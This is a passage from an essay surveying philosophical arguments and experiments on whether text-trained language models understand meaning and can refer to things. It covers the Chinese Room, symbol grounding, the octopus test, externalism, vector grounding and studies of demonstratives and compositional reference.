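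The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* also describes the robot reply, which would put the program in a robot with cameras and limbs. The reply implies that the original room lacks a connection between the symbols and the things they are about. Searle rejected it because the man would receive the camera's signals as more symbols.

### Going round the dictionary

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad called this missing connection the symbol grounding problem. Imagine trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary that defines Chinese words in Chinese. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, compare a model trained only on text to someone in this position. We can set out the reasoning like this:

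1. A dictionary explains words only with other words.
2. A reader who knows none of the words can't learn what any of them means by going from one to another.
3. So some words must get their meaning from something besides words.
4. A text-only model has only words to learn from.
5. So the words mean nothing to the model.

Harnad thought that people can talk about things they have never encountered. Someone who can recognise horses and stripes can learn from a book that a zebra looks like a striped horse. But at least a few words need a connection to the world.

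Premise 2 is the doubtful one. A reader who followed a dictionary's definitions from word to word for long enough would learn many relations between words, such as which are opposites and which name kinds of other things. If these relations are part of what the words mean, the reader would have learned some meaning. The relations might even be intricate enough to fit the world in only one way, but the reader would still need some experience of the world to fit them to. The grounding problem is therefore a good argument that form alone can't teach what words refer to, but not that it can't teach how their meanings relate.

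### The octopus

In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) applied this kind of argument to language models. In their story, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it becomes very good at predicting B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

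The octopus handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, it replies "Cool idea, great job!", which is good enough. But when a bear attacks and A asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, the octopus can't help, because it doesn't know what bears or sticks are.

Bender and Koller define form as any observable realisation of language, such as marks on a page. They define meaning as a relation:

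M ⊆ E × I

E is the set of expressions and I is the set of communicative intents, the things people want to get across. M contains pairs such as *Open the window!* and the intent of getting somebody to open a certain window. To understand an expression is to get from it to the intent. Their argument then has three premises:

1. Understanding requires recovering intents, which concern something outside language.
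2. A language model's training data contain expressions but not intents.
3. Expressions alone don't provide enough information to learn how they relate to intents.
4. So a model can't learn to understand language from expressions alone.

*On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding* (2023) objects that the conclusion follows from the definition of meaning. This objection is only partly fair, because premise 3 is a substantive claim about what people's words reveal, and it is the premise most open to doubt. People write as they do because of what they intend, so their text is evidence of their intentions. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, point out that we can build a theory of gravity from the moon's movements because gravity produces them.

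Bender and Koller come close to admitting this when they discuss programming. They say that a model trained only on Java code could not learn to run a program, since its training data doesn't show what programs do. But public code includes tests that state the output a program should give for a certain input. Bender and Koller reply that a learner could use these tests only if its developers had equipped it to interpret them. It isn't clear why that would be necessary, because a model has to learn how inputs relate to outputs to predict the rest of a test. Ordinary text contains similar evidence. If someone in a novel says "It's cold in here" and a guest gets up to close the window, the text provides evidence about what the speaker wanted.

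The bear example has also become less convincing. When Bender and Koller prompted GPT-2 for help with the bear, it generated "You're not going to get away with this!" Current models give sensible advice, though their developers train them on more than raw text, and Bender and Koller explicitly limited their argument to systems trained only to predict strings. But books contain plenty of useful advice about bears and sticks, so a reply to A was never a good test of whether the octopus knew what sticks were.

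Another of their examples is more convincing. Suppose a model is trained on English text and a separate collection of photographs, with nothing connecting the two, and is then asked how many dogs in a new photograph are jumping. Nothing in its training directly links the word *dog* to particular shapes.

Bender and Koller also cite research on children, who learn words by attending to the same things as another person. Dutch children who chose to watch German television did not learn German from it. But a system that learns differently from children may not need this shared attention.

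### How much an utterance leaves out

Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora*, give a mathematical version of the worry about intents. They start from this equation:

H(M | U) = H(M | U, C) + I(M; C | U)

Here M is the meaning that a speaker intends, U is the utterance and C is the context. The left side is how uncertain the meaning remains, in bits, for someone who has only the utterance. On the right, H(M | U, C) is the uncertainty that would remain even with the context, and I(M; C | U) is the uncertainty that the context would remove. When the number of possible meanings, |M|, is finite, the probability p of recovering the right one from the utterance has a limit:

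p ≤ 1 − (H(M | U) − H₂(p)) / log(|M| − 1)

H₂(p) is the uncertainty about whether the guess is right. Mandarin speakers, for example, often leave out the subject of a sentence. If someone says only the equivalent of "has left", and it is equally likely to be about any of four people, the uncertainty about the subject is 2 bits and the limit is 1 − (2 − 0.81) / 1.58, or about 0.25. So no system can guess correctly more than about a quarter of the time, however much text it has learned from.

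The theorem is sound, but it also applies to people. Anyone who found "has left" on a scrap of paper would have the same one chance in four. Cheng and Cotterell also count the earlier conversation, which a chatbot can read, as context. Their result shows that a single utterance can leave a speaker's intention open, but it doesn't show that a model can't learn what *left* means from text.

### Is there syntax without meaning?

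The principle behind the Chinese Room, which Searle later stated as an axiom, is that syntax by itself is not enough for semantics. This suggests that a computer has syntax and the only question is whether it also has meaning. In *The Language of Thought*, Crane (1990) argues that a mind could not have syntax alone. He was answering the philosopher Stephen Stich, who accepted that people have sentences in their heads but wanted psychologists to treat them as meaningless strings.

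Crane asks which properties of a brain state would make up its syntax. They can't simply be its physical properties, because many of those, including chemical ones, have nothing to do with syntax. Fodor's answer is that beliefs lead to a decision together because they share a symbol. If Alf believes that eggs are poisonous and that this is an egg, he will avoid eating it. We can identify the symbol his two beliefs share because both are about eggs.

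Stich can't identify the symbols by what the beliefs are about. He could try to identify them by the behaviour they cause, but we classify behaviour by its meaning too. Waving at a friend, saying "hi" and giving him a playful punch on the arm are all greetings, although the movements have little in common.

Stich could instead call any system syntactic if its parts combine and interact according to rules. Crane replies that a railway would then have syntax. A "well-formed train" has an engine and at least one carriage, and the timetable contains the rules for what each train does. It is absurd to say that a railway has syntax, so syntax must involve more than orderly cause and effect. Crane thinks it also requires meaning.

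He accepts that linguists can describe syntax without mentioning meaning, and that anyone can invent shapes and rules for combining them. But the inventor of such a system decides what counts as well formed, whereas people have to discover this in a real language.

Crane was not writing about language models, but his argument makes it harder to describe them as pure syntax. A model that is only an orderly system of causes, like the railway, has no syntax of its own, and a model that does have syntax also has some meaning. Neither possibility shows that the model understands English. The sentences it processes have syntax because English means something to people, and the model might be tracking that structure without understanding the sentences.

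Even so, tracking structure may involve a limited kind of meaning. Millière and Buckner hold that models represent syntactic features, such as whether a subject is plural. An internal state that represents *dogs* as plural is about something, though only the word and not any animals.

Hinzen's claim that grammar is never meaningless sounds similar to Crane's argument but goes further. Crane argues that a system must have some meaning for its structure to count as syntax, but he allows that meaning may not explain particular rules. Hinzen expects the rules themselves to contribute to reference and truth. If structural Case turned out to be meaningless, that would be a problem for Hinzen but not for Crane. Crane's argument is also compatible with Fodor's language of thought, which Hinzen thinks unnecessary.

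### Meaning as a place in a network

Piantadosi and Hill think the octopus argument starts from the wrong idea of meaning. They argue that a word's meaning comes mainly from its conceptual role, which is how the concept it expresses relates to other concepts. They ask us to imagine postage stamps made of clear glass, stamps too small to see and stamps that exist only online. Nobody learned the meaning of *postage stamp* by considering these cases, but we recognise them as stamps because people pay for them to have a letter delivered.

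Physics students can also reason with the equation "force equals mass times acceleration", although few could say what force or mass ultimately is. Other words, such as *justice*, don't seem to stand for any object. People can also think about an aphid-sized accordion, although no such thing exists.

These examples show that a word can be meaningful without standing for an object, but not that a whole vocabulary could be. People understand *aphid-sized accordion* because they know about aphids and accordions, and many have seen both.

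Suppose a learner has no experience of space but reads that north is opposite south, that east is opposite west, and that someone who faces north and turns right will face east. With a few more sentences like these, it can work out that someone who faces west and turns right will face north. It responds correctly and grasps how the directions relate, but it can't point north.

It also can't tell left from right. If we swap *left* with *right* and *east* with *west* in everything it has read, all the sentences are still true. For instance, "someone who faces north and turns right will face east" becomes "someone who faces north and turns left will face west", which is also true. So the learner could have both pairs the wrong way round, and nothing in these sentences would reveal it.

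With more text, such as sentences saying that the sun rises in the east and that most people write with their right hand, the words would no longer be interchangeable. But this only connects them with other words, such as *sun* and *hand*. To find out which way is east, the learner would need to see a sunrise or have some other contact with the world. It could then work out the other directions.

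Piantadosi and Hill cite research that is consistent with this view. A model trained on text recovered important parts of how colours relate to one another. Other models, given only a few examples connecting words to the world, could match the rest of their structure to it. Piantadosi and Hill treat reference as one part of a concept's role, and think reference matters for some concepts and not others. They do not claim that models have everything people have, and they expect experience of the world to enrich a model's concepts.

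Millière and Buckner raise several problems for this view. If meaning depends on the whole network, changing one belief might change the meaning of every word. It is also hard to derive what would make a sentence true from relations between symbols. And the philosopher Ned Block, who developed the theory, included perception and action in a concept's role, so a text-only model would have at most part of that role. This last problem is the most serious for the claim that models have human concepts, but Piantadosi and Hill claim only that models have some of what makes up human concepts.

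#### Inference

Inferentialism, a related view developed by the philosopher Robert Brandom, explains meaning by the inferences that speakers are entitled or committed to make. Someone who says that Rex is a collie is committed to saying that Rex is a dog, but not the other way round. This commitment is more than the association between *collie* and *dog*, which Hinzen pointed out is the same in both directions, and more than the two words' tendency to appear in similar contexts.

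Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, argue that inferentialism suits language models because it doesn't begin with a relation between words and the world. They reject the idea that meaning consists of truth conditions, partly because it would imply that models produce meaningless language, which they find counterintuitive. This reason assumes that models' output has meaning, which Bender and Koller deny.

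Brandom's theory also needs norms, since speakers can make inferences they shouldn't. Arai and Tsugawa look for these norms in training on human feedback, in which people rank a model's answers, and propose that truth for a model is a kind of consensus. But people can agree on a false answer. Feedback can also push a model towards answers that people approve of without making it responsible for what it says in the way a speaker is. The inferentialist case is therefore stronger as an account of the pattern of a model's inferences than as an argument that the model is committed to anything.

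### Matching up languages without a dictionary

In *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, Søgaard (2025) separates inferential semantics (relations between pieces of text) from referential semantics (relations between words and the world). He counts 16 logically possible positions on whether language models and chatbots have each kind, and why. He finds that people have defended five of these positions and argues for a sixth, that language models and chatbots have both kinds.

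Søgaard's case for inferential semantics starts from the point that models are too small to memorise most of their training text, so they need some other way to predict it. A model that represents cars as vehicles can predict sentences it has never seen about people buying cars. He suspects that even people who say models have only syntax would accept this but decline to call it meaning.

He then argues that models have more than inferential semantics:

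1. If models learned only syntax and inferential relations, nobody could use them to produce a bilingual dictionary without some translations to start from.
2. Researchers can do this.
3. So models have learned something more.

The method relies on the lists of numbers that models use to represent words. We can think of each list as a point in space, with words like *dog* and *cat* close together. Researchers build one such space from English text and another from, say, German text. The two spaces often have such similar shapes that a program can align them without being given any translations, and *dog* ends up near *Hund*.

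This result is striking, but premise 1 seems wrong. The spaces match because English words relate to one another much as German words do, and inferential semantics is about these relations. Someone who knew neither of two languages could match every word of one with a word of the other and still not know what any of the words was about. Bender and Koller anticipated this case in 2020, saying that if such translation became accurate, it would show that translating does not require understanding.

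Søgaard's better evidence comes from studies that match words with the internal representations of image models. He calls a relation to such a representation weak reference and a relation to the world strong reference, and he claims evidence only for weak reference. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) makes a similar case using text, images, sound and brain signals, and concludes that text alone can contain implicit grounding.

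The matches do show that text preserves much of the structure of what people see and hear. This answers part of the octopus argument, because an octopus that had learned this structure might need only a short visit to the islands to work out which things were coconuts. But until then, it would have nothing to match its words with.

### Following the rules of invented languages

A language model could give correct responses by recycling familiar phrases. Critics who worry about this call language models "stochastic parrots", a term Bender and colleagues introduced in 2021. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) tested a strong version of the idea, that superficial patterns, such as which words tend to occur together, can explain everything models do. They described invented languages to models in English and asked the models to use them, without giving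 any examples of correct answers. The rules required text that would be very unlikely in ordinary English.

They tested GPT-4o, OLMo, Llama and two versions of Qwen, one of which reasoned step by step before answering. Each model produced 50 outputs for each of seven tasks. Three of the tasks involved stories and pairs of letters that are rare in English. One prompt asked for an ordinary story. Another contained a list of the rare pairs but still asked for a story in ordinary English. The last presented the pairs as the building blocks of a new language and asked for a story in it. The table shows the median share of letter pairs in the stories that came from the rare list:

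| Model | Ordinary story | English story, with the list in the prompt | Story in the new language |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0.2% | 56.6% |
| OLMo | 0% | 0.6% | 70.7% |
| Qwen with reasoning | 0% | 2.1% | 62.9% |

Seeing the rare letter pairs had only a small effect, so these models were not just repeating unusual material from the prompt. How they used that material depended on the instructions. But the test counted letter pairs without checking whether they formed a language, so meaningless strings could have scored just as well.

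In two more tasks, the models had to add an irrelevant extra verb, marked with the ending *-qw*, beside each main verb. When the instructions also required the extra verb to be unrelated in meaning to the main one, every model chose less similar verbs. This is evidence that the models could use relations between meanings in a way that ordinary text would discourage.

The translation tasks are the most informative because they have correct answers. In one, *-qw* marked the past tense in the first language but the future in the second, and the other tense endings changed too, so a model that copied the endings would get the tenses wrong. The model had to combine about 15 such rules. The other translation task had about 17 rules, and its answer used mainly numbers and punctuation, with no characters from the prompt.

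On the first translation task, all the models came closer to the right answer than random strings did. On the harder one, Qwen with reasoning had a median similarity to the correct answer of 0.65 out of 1. GPT-4o scored 0.06, and OLMo and Llama scored 0. Qwen with reasoning also sometimes produced exactly the right translation. Zimmerman and colleagues searched eight large collections of training text for parts of their prompts and answers and found no sign that the models could have memorised them.

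Common word sequences do not easily explain an exact translation under so many unfamiliar rules. The translation is good evidence that at least one model can respond correctly by working out how the parts of a new system relate. Searle never doubts that the man in the room understands the English rules, and these models also received rules in English and applied them to strange symbols. But Searle would say that the models were handling the English as mere symbols too, and no experiment on their outputs could prove him wrong.

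The study doesn't test whether models know what words are about, because a model could translate a sentence about a cat without connecting *cat* with any animal. It also provides little evidence about learning from form alone. Llama was the only model tested whose training came close to pure text prediction, and it had the weakest results. In the new-language story task, Llama used rare letter pairs no more reliably than when the list merely appeared in the prompt. The more successful models had further training, such as practice in following instructions, so their success doesn't show that predicting text would have been enough.

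## Can the words of a text-trained model refer to things in the world?

A text-trained model could be connected with things in the world through the sentences it produces or through its internal states, and one connection can exist without the other. For example, an encyclopedia refers to thousands of people, although the book has no internal states about any of them. A hawk presumably has internal states about mice but no words for them.

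### Words with a history

Mandelkern and Linzen (2024), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, imagine two ways in which the sentence *Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete* might appear. In one, ants at a picnic happen to leave a trail in the sand that looks like the sentence. In the other, a student called Luke sends the sentence in a text message.

Luke has read only one sentence about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, and it led him to believe, wrongly, that Peano proved arithmetic is incomplete. Kurt Gödel proved that, so the one substantive thing Luke believes about Peano is true of Gödel instead. But unlike the ants' trail, which isn't about anyone, Luke's message is about Peano, which is why it is false.

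Luke has never met Peano and couldn't tell him from Gödel, so neither experience nor knowledge can explain why his use of the name refers to Peano. Mandelkern and Linzen explain it with externalism, the view that reference depends partly on things outside the speaker's head. Luke got the name from a writer, who got it from someone else, in a chain that leads back to Peano. The philosopher Hilary Putnam added that speakers rely on experts. Many people can't tell an elm from a beech, but if they point at an elm and say "this is a beech", they say something false about beeches.

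A text-only model gets the name *Peano* from the same kind of source as Luke does. In their octopus argument, Bender and Koller assume that such a model has only form to learn from. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that people have a history of using these forms to refer, and that a speaker's word can refer even if the speaker has no access to that history.

They do not claim to have proved that models' words refer. Their conclusion depends on whether a model belongs to a community of speakers in the relevant sense. Membership may require at least an unspoken intention to use words as the community does, of the sort we credit to small children. They leave open whether models can have such an intention.

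Their last example is Izzy, who has lived in a sensory deprivation chamber since birth. His only contact with the world is a screen that displays text and sends messages in response to his brainwaves. He gradually learns to use it, and one day writes "Get me out of here!" Most people would agree that Izzy can refer to Peano. This is good evidence that a speaker can refer to things without ever perceiving them. It is weaker evidence about models. Izzy is a human who wants to get out, and we may be crediting him with reference because we assume he means what he writes.

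### Is history enough?

Like Mandelkern and Linzen, Ostertag (2025) draws on Saul Kripke, one of the founders of externalism. But Ostertag points out in *Language Models and Externalism* that Kripke did not think a name's history was enough to determine what it refers to. Kripke thought people who learn a name must also intend to use it for the same thing as the person they learned it from. Someone who hears of Napoleon and names a pet aardvark *Napoleon* got the name from people who used it for the emperor, but now uses it for the aardvark.

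Ostertag also argues that history alone can't explain what *water* refers to. Putnam imagined a planet, Twin Earth, whose rivers contain a liquid that looks and behaves like water but has a different chemical composition, XYZ. On Twin Earth *water* refers to XYZ, while here it refers to H₂O, even if nobody on either planet knows any chemistry. Mandelkern and Linzen attribute the difference to history, because our word developed around H₂O and theirs around XYZ.

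This explains why our word doesn't refer to XYZ, but not why it doesn't refer to oxygen. Every molecule of H₂O contains oxygen, so whenever people have used *water* in the presence of H₂O, oxygen has been present too. Ostertag considers whether we could rely on chemists to settle what the word refers to. But chemists use it differently when they want a warm water bath and when they are running an experiment that is sensitive to isotopes, so we would need to know which of their uses determine its reference.

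The argument about oxygen is convincing about how *water* first got its reference, since early speakers were presumably interested in the liquid and not in one of its ingredients. But people have already given *water* its reference, so a model needs only to pass it on, and Kripke's requirement of an intention is the more serious obstacle to that. Ostertag accepts that nothing in principle prevents models' words from referring if models can have such intentions, or if reference doesn't require them.

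### Grammar and a speaker

Baggio and Murphy, in *On the referential capacity of language models*, object that externalists concentrate on names and on words for natural kinds, such as *water*. It is much less clear what the history of words like *democracy* or *love* would lead back to. Words like *here*, *now* and *us* are harder still, because what they refer to changes with the speaker and the situation.

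Baggio and Murphy draw on Hinzen to argue that, in many cases, reference requires grammar that works together with conceptual and other mental systems, and a speaker with intentions who is located in physical and social space and time. They think models do not meet these requirements. Hinzen did not apply his account to models in the work they cite.

But a model can produce a phrase like *the dog I saw yesterday* with all the grammar that Hinzen says reference requires. The objection therefore has to be that the words have no speaker at a particular time and place, or that the grammar isn't connected to a mind in the right way.

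Baggio and Murphy want to keep the idea that a model's sentences can be true or false. If a model writes that Peano taught in Bologna, we want to be able to say that it is wrong, and not just that we have interpreted some marks as a false sentence. They suggest that a model's summary of physics papers can be *about* electrons, in the sense that it has the same subject matter as if a person had written it, although the model doesn't refer to electrons. They disagree with Mandelkern and Linzen less than it first seems, because Mandelkern and Linzen also separate whether words refer from whether the model itself does.

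### Are the outputs meaningless?

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, go further. Their argument has two premises:

1. An expression has a literal meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produces it has the right intentions and other attitudes.
2. Language models don't have these attitudes.
3. So what they produce has no literal meaning.

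To support the first premise, they imagine that Sita sees a cricket bat stuck in a window, mistakes it for the flying animal and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see what it is and naturally takes her to be talking about the cricket bat, which would make her sentence true. But most people would judge that what she said was false, so her intention seems to have fixed what *bat* meant.

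Intentions also seem to matter in *Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses*. Either woman could be wearing the glasses, and they could belong to either. *Malik is quite tall* doesn't specify whom Malik is being compared with. If he is five years old and 130 cm tall, he is tall for his age but short for a human being. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that if a model produced these sentences with no intention behind them, there would be no fact about what the sentences meant.

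These cases would show only that some outputs are indeterminate, so Hattiangadi and Schoubye add a more general argument. Any string of letters could belong to countless possible languages, and even *boot* means different things in Britain and Canada. A speaker needs some attitude, perhaps an unconscious one, that connects the string to one set of conventions.

*Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (Grindrod, 2024) had already argued against making the meaning of a model's words depend on whether the model has meaningful mental states. Grindrod recommends using theories of how words get their meaning, because words belong to a language that exists before any particular user. One such theory is Gareth Evans's account of names, in which some people know a name's bearer personally and help keep the name attached to its bearer, while others pick the name up from them. Grindrod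 thinks models can use names as the second group does, but can't do what the first group does.

Recorded announcements make it plausible that words can refer to things without a speaker who intends them to. When a recorded voice at a station announces that the train to Leeds is late, there may be nobody who intends to say anything at that moment, but the announcement is still about a train, and it is false if the train is on time. Somebody did intend the system to announce delays, whereas nobody plans a chatbot's individual sentences. But if a chatbot answers an English question in English, its training and its readers both connect the reply with English conventions, and it is hard to see what an extra intention would add. Where the conventions and the surrounding text leave *bat* ambiguous, the output may have no definite meaning, but this does not show that everything a model produces is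 meaningless.

Some of the evidence for the second premise is also weak. Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that a model represents *bat* with the same list of numbers whether the word means the animal or the sports equipment. This is true when the word enters the network, but later layers adjust the numbers to the context. Mandelkern and Linzen cite research on BERT, an early language model, in which the numbers for an ambiguous word formed separate clusters for its different senses.

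Hattiangadi and Schoubye also argue that any intentions a model has are intentions to predict tokens, because that is what developers train it to do. But something produced by a selection process need not intend what it was selected for. Evolution, for example, favoured people who had children, and people intend many other things.

They don't require conscious intentions either. On their account, Sita's intention consists in her thought about the animal explaining why she says *bat*. A model may well have an inner state that distinguishes the animal from the equipment and causes it to write *bat*. Whether such a state is about animals at all is still disputed.

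### Two conditions for inner states

Harnad's question about how symbols connect with the world also arises for the states inside a language model, which are vectors (lists of numbers). *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) distinguishes five things that researchers call grounding. Four of them link a representation to perception and movement, to other words, to a store of knowledge, or to what people in a conversation mutually understand. None of these four explains how a representation comes to be about the world. That requires the fifth, referential grounding, for which the paper draws two conditions from mainstream philosophical theories of representation.

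One condition is that the state carries information about something in the world. This isn't enough, because smoke carries information about fire but doesn't represent it, and can't be wrong about it. Evolution, learning or training must also have favoured the state because it carries that information. For example, evolution favoured certain neurons in the visual system because they respond to edges. Detecting edges is therefore their function, and if one of them fires when there is no edge, it misrepresents what is there.

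An invented case about mushrooms shows how a text-only model could meet both conditions:

1. People eat death caps, fall ill and write about it.
2. A model trained on their writing develops an inner state that becomes active when the text is about a poisonous mushroom.
3. In further training, people ask the model which mushrooms are safe and reward accurate answers. The state helps to produce these answers, so training preserves it.
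4. If the state later becomes active for a harmless mushroom, it has misrepresented that mushroom as poisonous.

By the second step, the state carries information about mushrooms, although only through what people wrote. The third step gives the state the right kind of history, because it survives training by helping the model to be right about mushrooms. The fourth shows that the state can misrepresent them. The account does not imply that the model understands anything or has a mind, as Coelho Mollo and Millière emphasise.

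In a 2026 summary of their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière say their most straightforward argument is the one based on this kind of further training. They argue more tentatively that predicting text may sometimes be enough for reference. Some models have learned to predict legal moves in a board game from records of moves alone. Researchers found internal states in these models that encode the board position and affect which moves the models predict. Training plausibly favoured these states because keeping track of the board helps to predict the next move. However, legal moves depend strictly on the state of the board, and few subjects people write about are so orderly.

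Grindrod doubts that further training could make the difference between having meaning and lacking it. In 2024 he called it relatively marginal because most of what made models impressive came from predicting text. This argument is less persuasive now that further training accounts for much more of what models can do. It was also never clear why the stage of training that makes a model's states useful should be the stage that makes them about something.

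### Frogs and settlers on Mars

Cojocariu, in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, accepts that training selects some inner states over others, but argues that it selects them for producing text that people approve of, rather than for representing the world correctly. The theories that Coelho Mollo and Millière rely on got their plausibility from animals that need to represent the world correctly to survive. A frog whose visual system mistakes shadows for flies, for example, goes hungry. On this view, a model is connected to the world only through the people who judge its answers, who are in contact with the world themselves.

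In the mushroom example, a model that is wrong about death caps doesn't fall ill. If the people who rate its answers believe that any mushroom that peels easily is safe, training will favour states that fit this myth. This is a problem for the claim that approval selects for truth, but it doesn't apply equally to all training. When a reward depends on whether a program runs, for instance, the developers' false beliefs won't make a broken program work. Selection then depends on what the program does rather than on anyone's opinion of the text, although programs are a small part of what models write about.

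Cojocariu also imagines settlers who take a model from Earth to Mars. The settlers' language soon adapts, so that *outside* means somewhere without breathable air and *heavy* no longer means quite what it did. The model keeps generating advice to step outside for fresh air until it is trained on text the settlers have written. Its inner states follow what people have written about the world, not the world itself.

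The suggestion would be dangerous because it is false, and it would be odd to call words false if they weren't about anything. A relative on Earth could make the same mistake in a letter, and nobody would conclude that the relative couldn't refer to the outdoors. The example does show how much a model depends on others to keep its information current, whereas the relative could fly to Mars and find out.

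Training on recordings instead of text would not necessarily fix this, according to Coelho Mollo and Millière. They imagine a network trained on recordings of everything that millions of people have seen, heard and done. It learns to predict the next few seconds of a recording, as a language model predicts the next word. The network would contain far more information than a language model about how the world is organised, but that information would still come only from other people's encounters with the world. They find some newer robots more interesting, because these are trained on images, language and movements together, in a way that favours inner states that help the robot to act successfully.

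*Language Models Can Resolve Reference Compositionally, But It's Not Their Native Strength* (Evelo, Fowlie and Paperno, 2026) and other experiments study the narrower question of whether models can identify what an expression picks out in a described situation. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (Rhee, 2026) gives a reason to take such abilities seriously. We can't inspect the connection between another person's word and its object, so we judge that people are referring to Paris from how they use the name, for example whether they distinguish the French capital from Paris, Texas, and accept corrections. Rhee concludes that models may have a form of reference derived from ours, though not the human kind.

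### What does a model's "I" pick out?

The externalist explanation of *Peano* doesn't extend to *I*. The people who wrote a model's training text used *Peano* to refer to one man, so a model that inherits the name from them can refer to him too. But each of them used *I* to refer to himself or herself. If a model's *I* kept the reference it had in the training text, it would refer to millions of other people. A model can inherit only the rule that *I* refers to whoever is speaking, and for that rule to give the model's *I* a referent, something has to count as the speaker.

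This is where Hinzen's account is most demanding, because *I*, at the top of his scale of reference, depends entirely on the deictic frame of speaker, hearer and topic. A conversation with a chatbot supplies some of this frame. The user writes *you*, the chatbot writes *I*, and both words seem to concern the same thing, but what that thing is varies with the sentence:

| What a chatbot might write | What *I* would have to pick out for it to be true |
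|---|---|
| *I learned English from text* | the trained network, which many conversations share |
| *I misread your first question* | whatever produced the earlier replies in this conversation |
| *I grew up on a farm in Devon*, in a story | a character that the model is playing |

A person's *I* can also be unclear, as when an actor speaks on stage, but there is normally one human being who serves as the default referent. Baggio and Murphy conclude that neither the model nor the characters it plays occupy the kind of space that would give *I* and *here* suitable referents.

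Their conclusion is most convincing for *here*. When a chatbot writes *it is raining here*, the word might pick out the data centre where the computation runs, but neither the chatbot nor the user normally means that, and copies of one model can run in several data centres at once. But *here is your summary* works because it points to a place in the text, as does *this paragraph*. *This dog* works if the conversation has already mentioned a dog, but a text-only model can't use it to single out a dog in the room. By contrast, when Izzy writes "Get me out of here!", *me* picks out Izzy and *here* picks out the chamber, whether or not he knows what a chamber is.

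Even if the rules of English give a chatbot's *I* a referent, the model may lack the kind of thought that people express with the word. If it read a record of its own earlier actions that didn't identify the system responsible, it would be in a similar position to Lingens, the amnesiac in the library. Telling it "that was you" might change what it did next, for example by leading it to correct its mistake. *You* and *I* would then have some of the practical importance for the model that they have for people. But the same change in behavior could occur if the model had only learned how a character should respond to such news.

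### "This" and "that" across a table

Wang, Chersoni and Huang (2026), in *Do LLMs Capture Embodied Cognition and Cultural Variation?*, tested whether models interpret *this* and *that* as people do. In one scene, Ava and Irie stand at opposite ends of a long table with three plates of fruit, one near each woman and one in the middle. The reader takes the part of Ava. One of the women says "Eat this plate of fruit" or "Eat that plate of fruit", someone eats it, and the reader chooses where there is still fruit: near Ava, near Irie, in the middle, or all of these.

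If Ava says *this plate*, the obvious reading is that the plate near her is now empty, which leaves the other two. If Irie says it, the plate near Irie is empty. The researchers collected 6,400 answers from 320 native speakers of English or Chinese, but only 40 speakers of each language saw the version that relied on *this* and *that* alone. The researchers also ran five models from 2025 ten times on each question. They didn't treat any answer as correct, because people disagreed. The figures show how often English speakers, and models answering in English, chose the two plates that the obvious reading leaves:

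| | Ava says *this* | Ava says *that* | Irie says *this* | Irie says *that* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English speakers | 76.5% | 81.5% | 62.5% | 64% |
| GPT-5.1 | 72% | 30% | 60% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 48% | 34% | 48% | 24% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62% | 10% | 36% | 16% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 22% | 0% | 10% | 4% |
| Qwen3 Max | 20% | 0% | 0% | 2% |

GPT-5.1's answers were close to people's when the word was *this*, but no model's answers were close when it was *that*. The models often answered that there was still fruit in all three places, an answer almost no person gave. Qwen gave it in at least 76% of cases in every English condition. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models don't understand the contrast between near and far.

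There are other possible explanations. *That plate* could also mean the middle one, so a cautious reader might not rule out any of the three. Wang and colleagues consider this possibility but treat such caution as a failure to see what the question is about. Their instructions also included an answer template that listed all four options, which may have encouraged the answer. Some of the models' answers were only incomplete. When Ava said *that*, Gemini chose just the plate near Ava 48% of the time, which fits the obvious reading except that it leaves out the middle plate.

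Chinese speakers adopted Irie's point of view more reliably than English speakers did, with 86% giving the expected answer when Irie said *this*. But when Ava said *that*, the Chinese speakers split between the expected answer (52%) and its opposite (44.5%). The researchers report that the models did not reproduce this difference between the languages.

Models did better when the sentence also contained a pronoun, as in *that plate of yours*. When Ava was speaking, Claude's share of expected answers rose from 34% to 80%, compared with 89.5% for people. This is surprising given Hinzen's scale, which places personal pronouns above *this dog* and so might suggest that they are harder. The question states who is speaking, so a reader can work out from the text whose plate is *yours*, but to interpret *that*, the reader has to imagine where things are relative to the speaker. These models seem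 to have more difficulty with spatial relations than with grammar.

### Finding the friend of a parent

Evelo and colleagues tested whether models can use the structure of a phrase to work out whom it refers to. They invented six people and listed who was whose friend, enemy, parent or child. They then asked questions such as *Who is the friend of the parent of Amber?* To answer, the model has to find Amber's parent and then that parent's friend. In another version of the task, the model had to write the phrase as a formula, friend(parent(amber)), without identifying the person it refers to.

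Five models answered 1,280 questions each. Some questions used longer phrases, with up to five relations, and some replaced names and relations with arbitrary letters. Thirty-two people answered eight questions each, all with only two relations.

| | Naming the person | Writing the formula |
|---|---|---|
| People | 82.8% | 71.1% |
| Models | 79.8% | 95.0% |

Evelo and colleagues interpret the results to mean that people are good at finding referents because they learn language by interacting with the world, while models are good at turning one notation into another. They think the results support Bender and Koller's view that models lack a connection between language and the world.

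The comparison favours people less than it seems to, because the models' figures include the longer phrases. On phrases with two relations, the models averaged 93% across both tasks. Even if they wrote every formula correctly, they must have named the right person at least 86% of the time, slightly more often than people did. People struggled with formulas mainly because of the arbitrary letters, scoring 53% when the formulas used them. When the formulas used ordinary English words, people scored 89%, compared with 84% for naming the person in English, a difference that could be due to chance.

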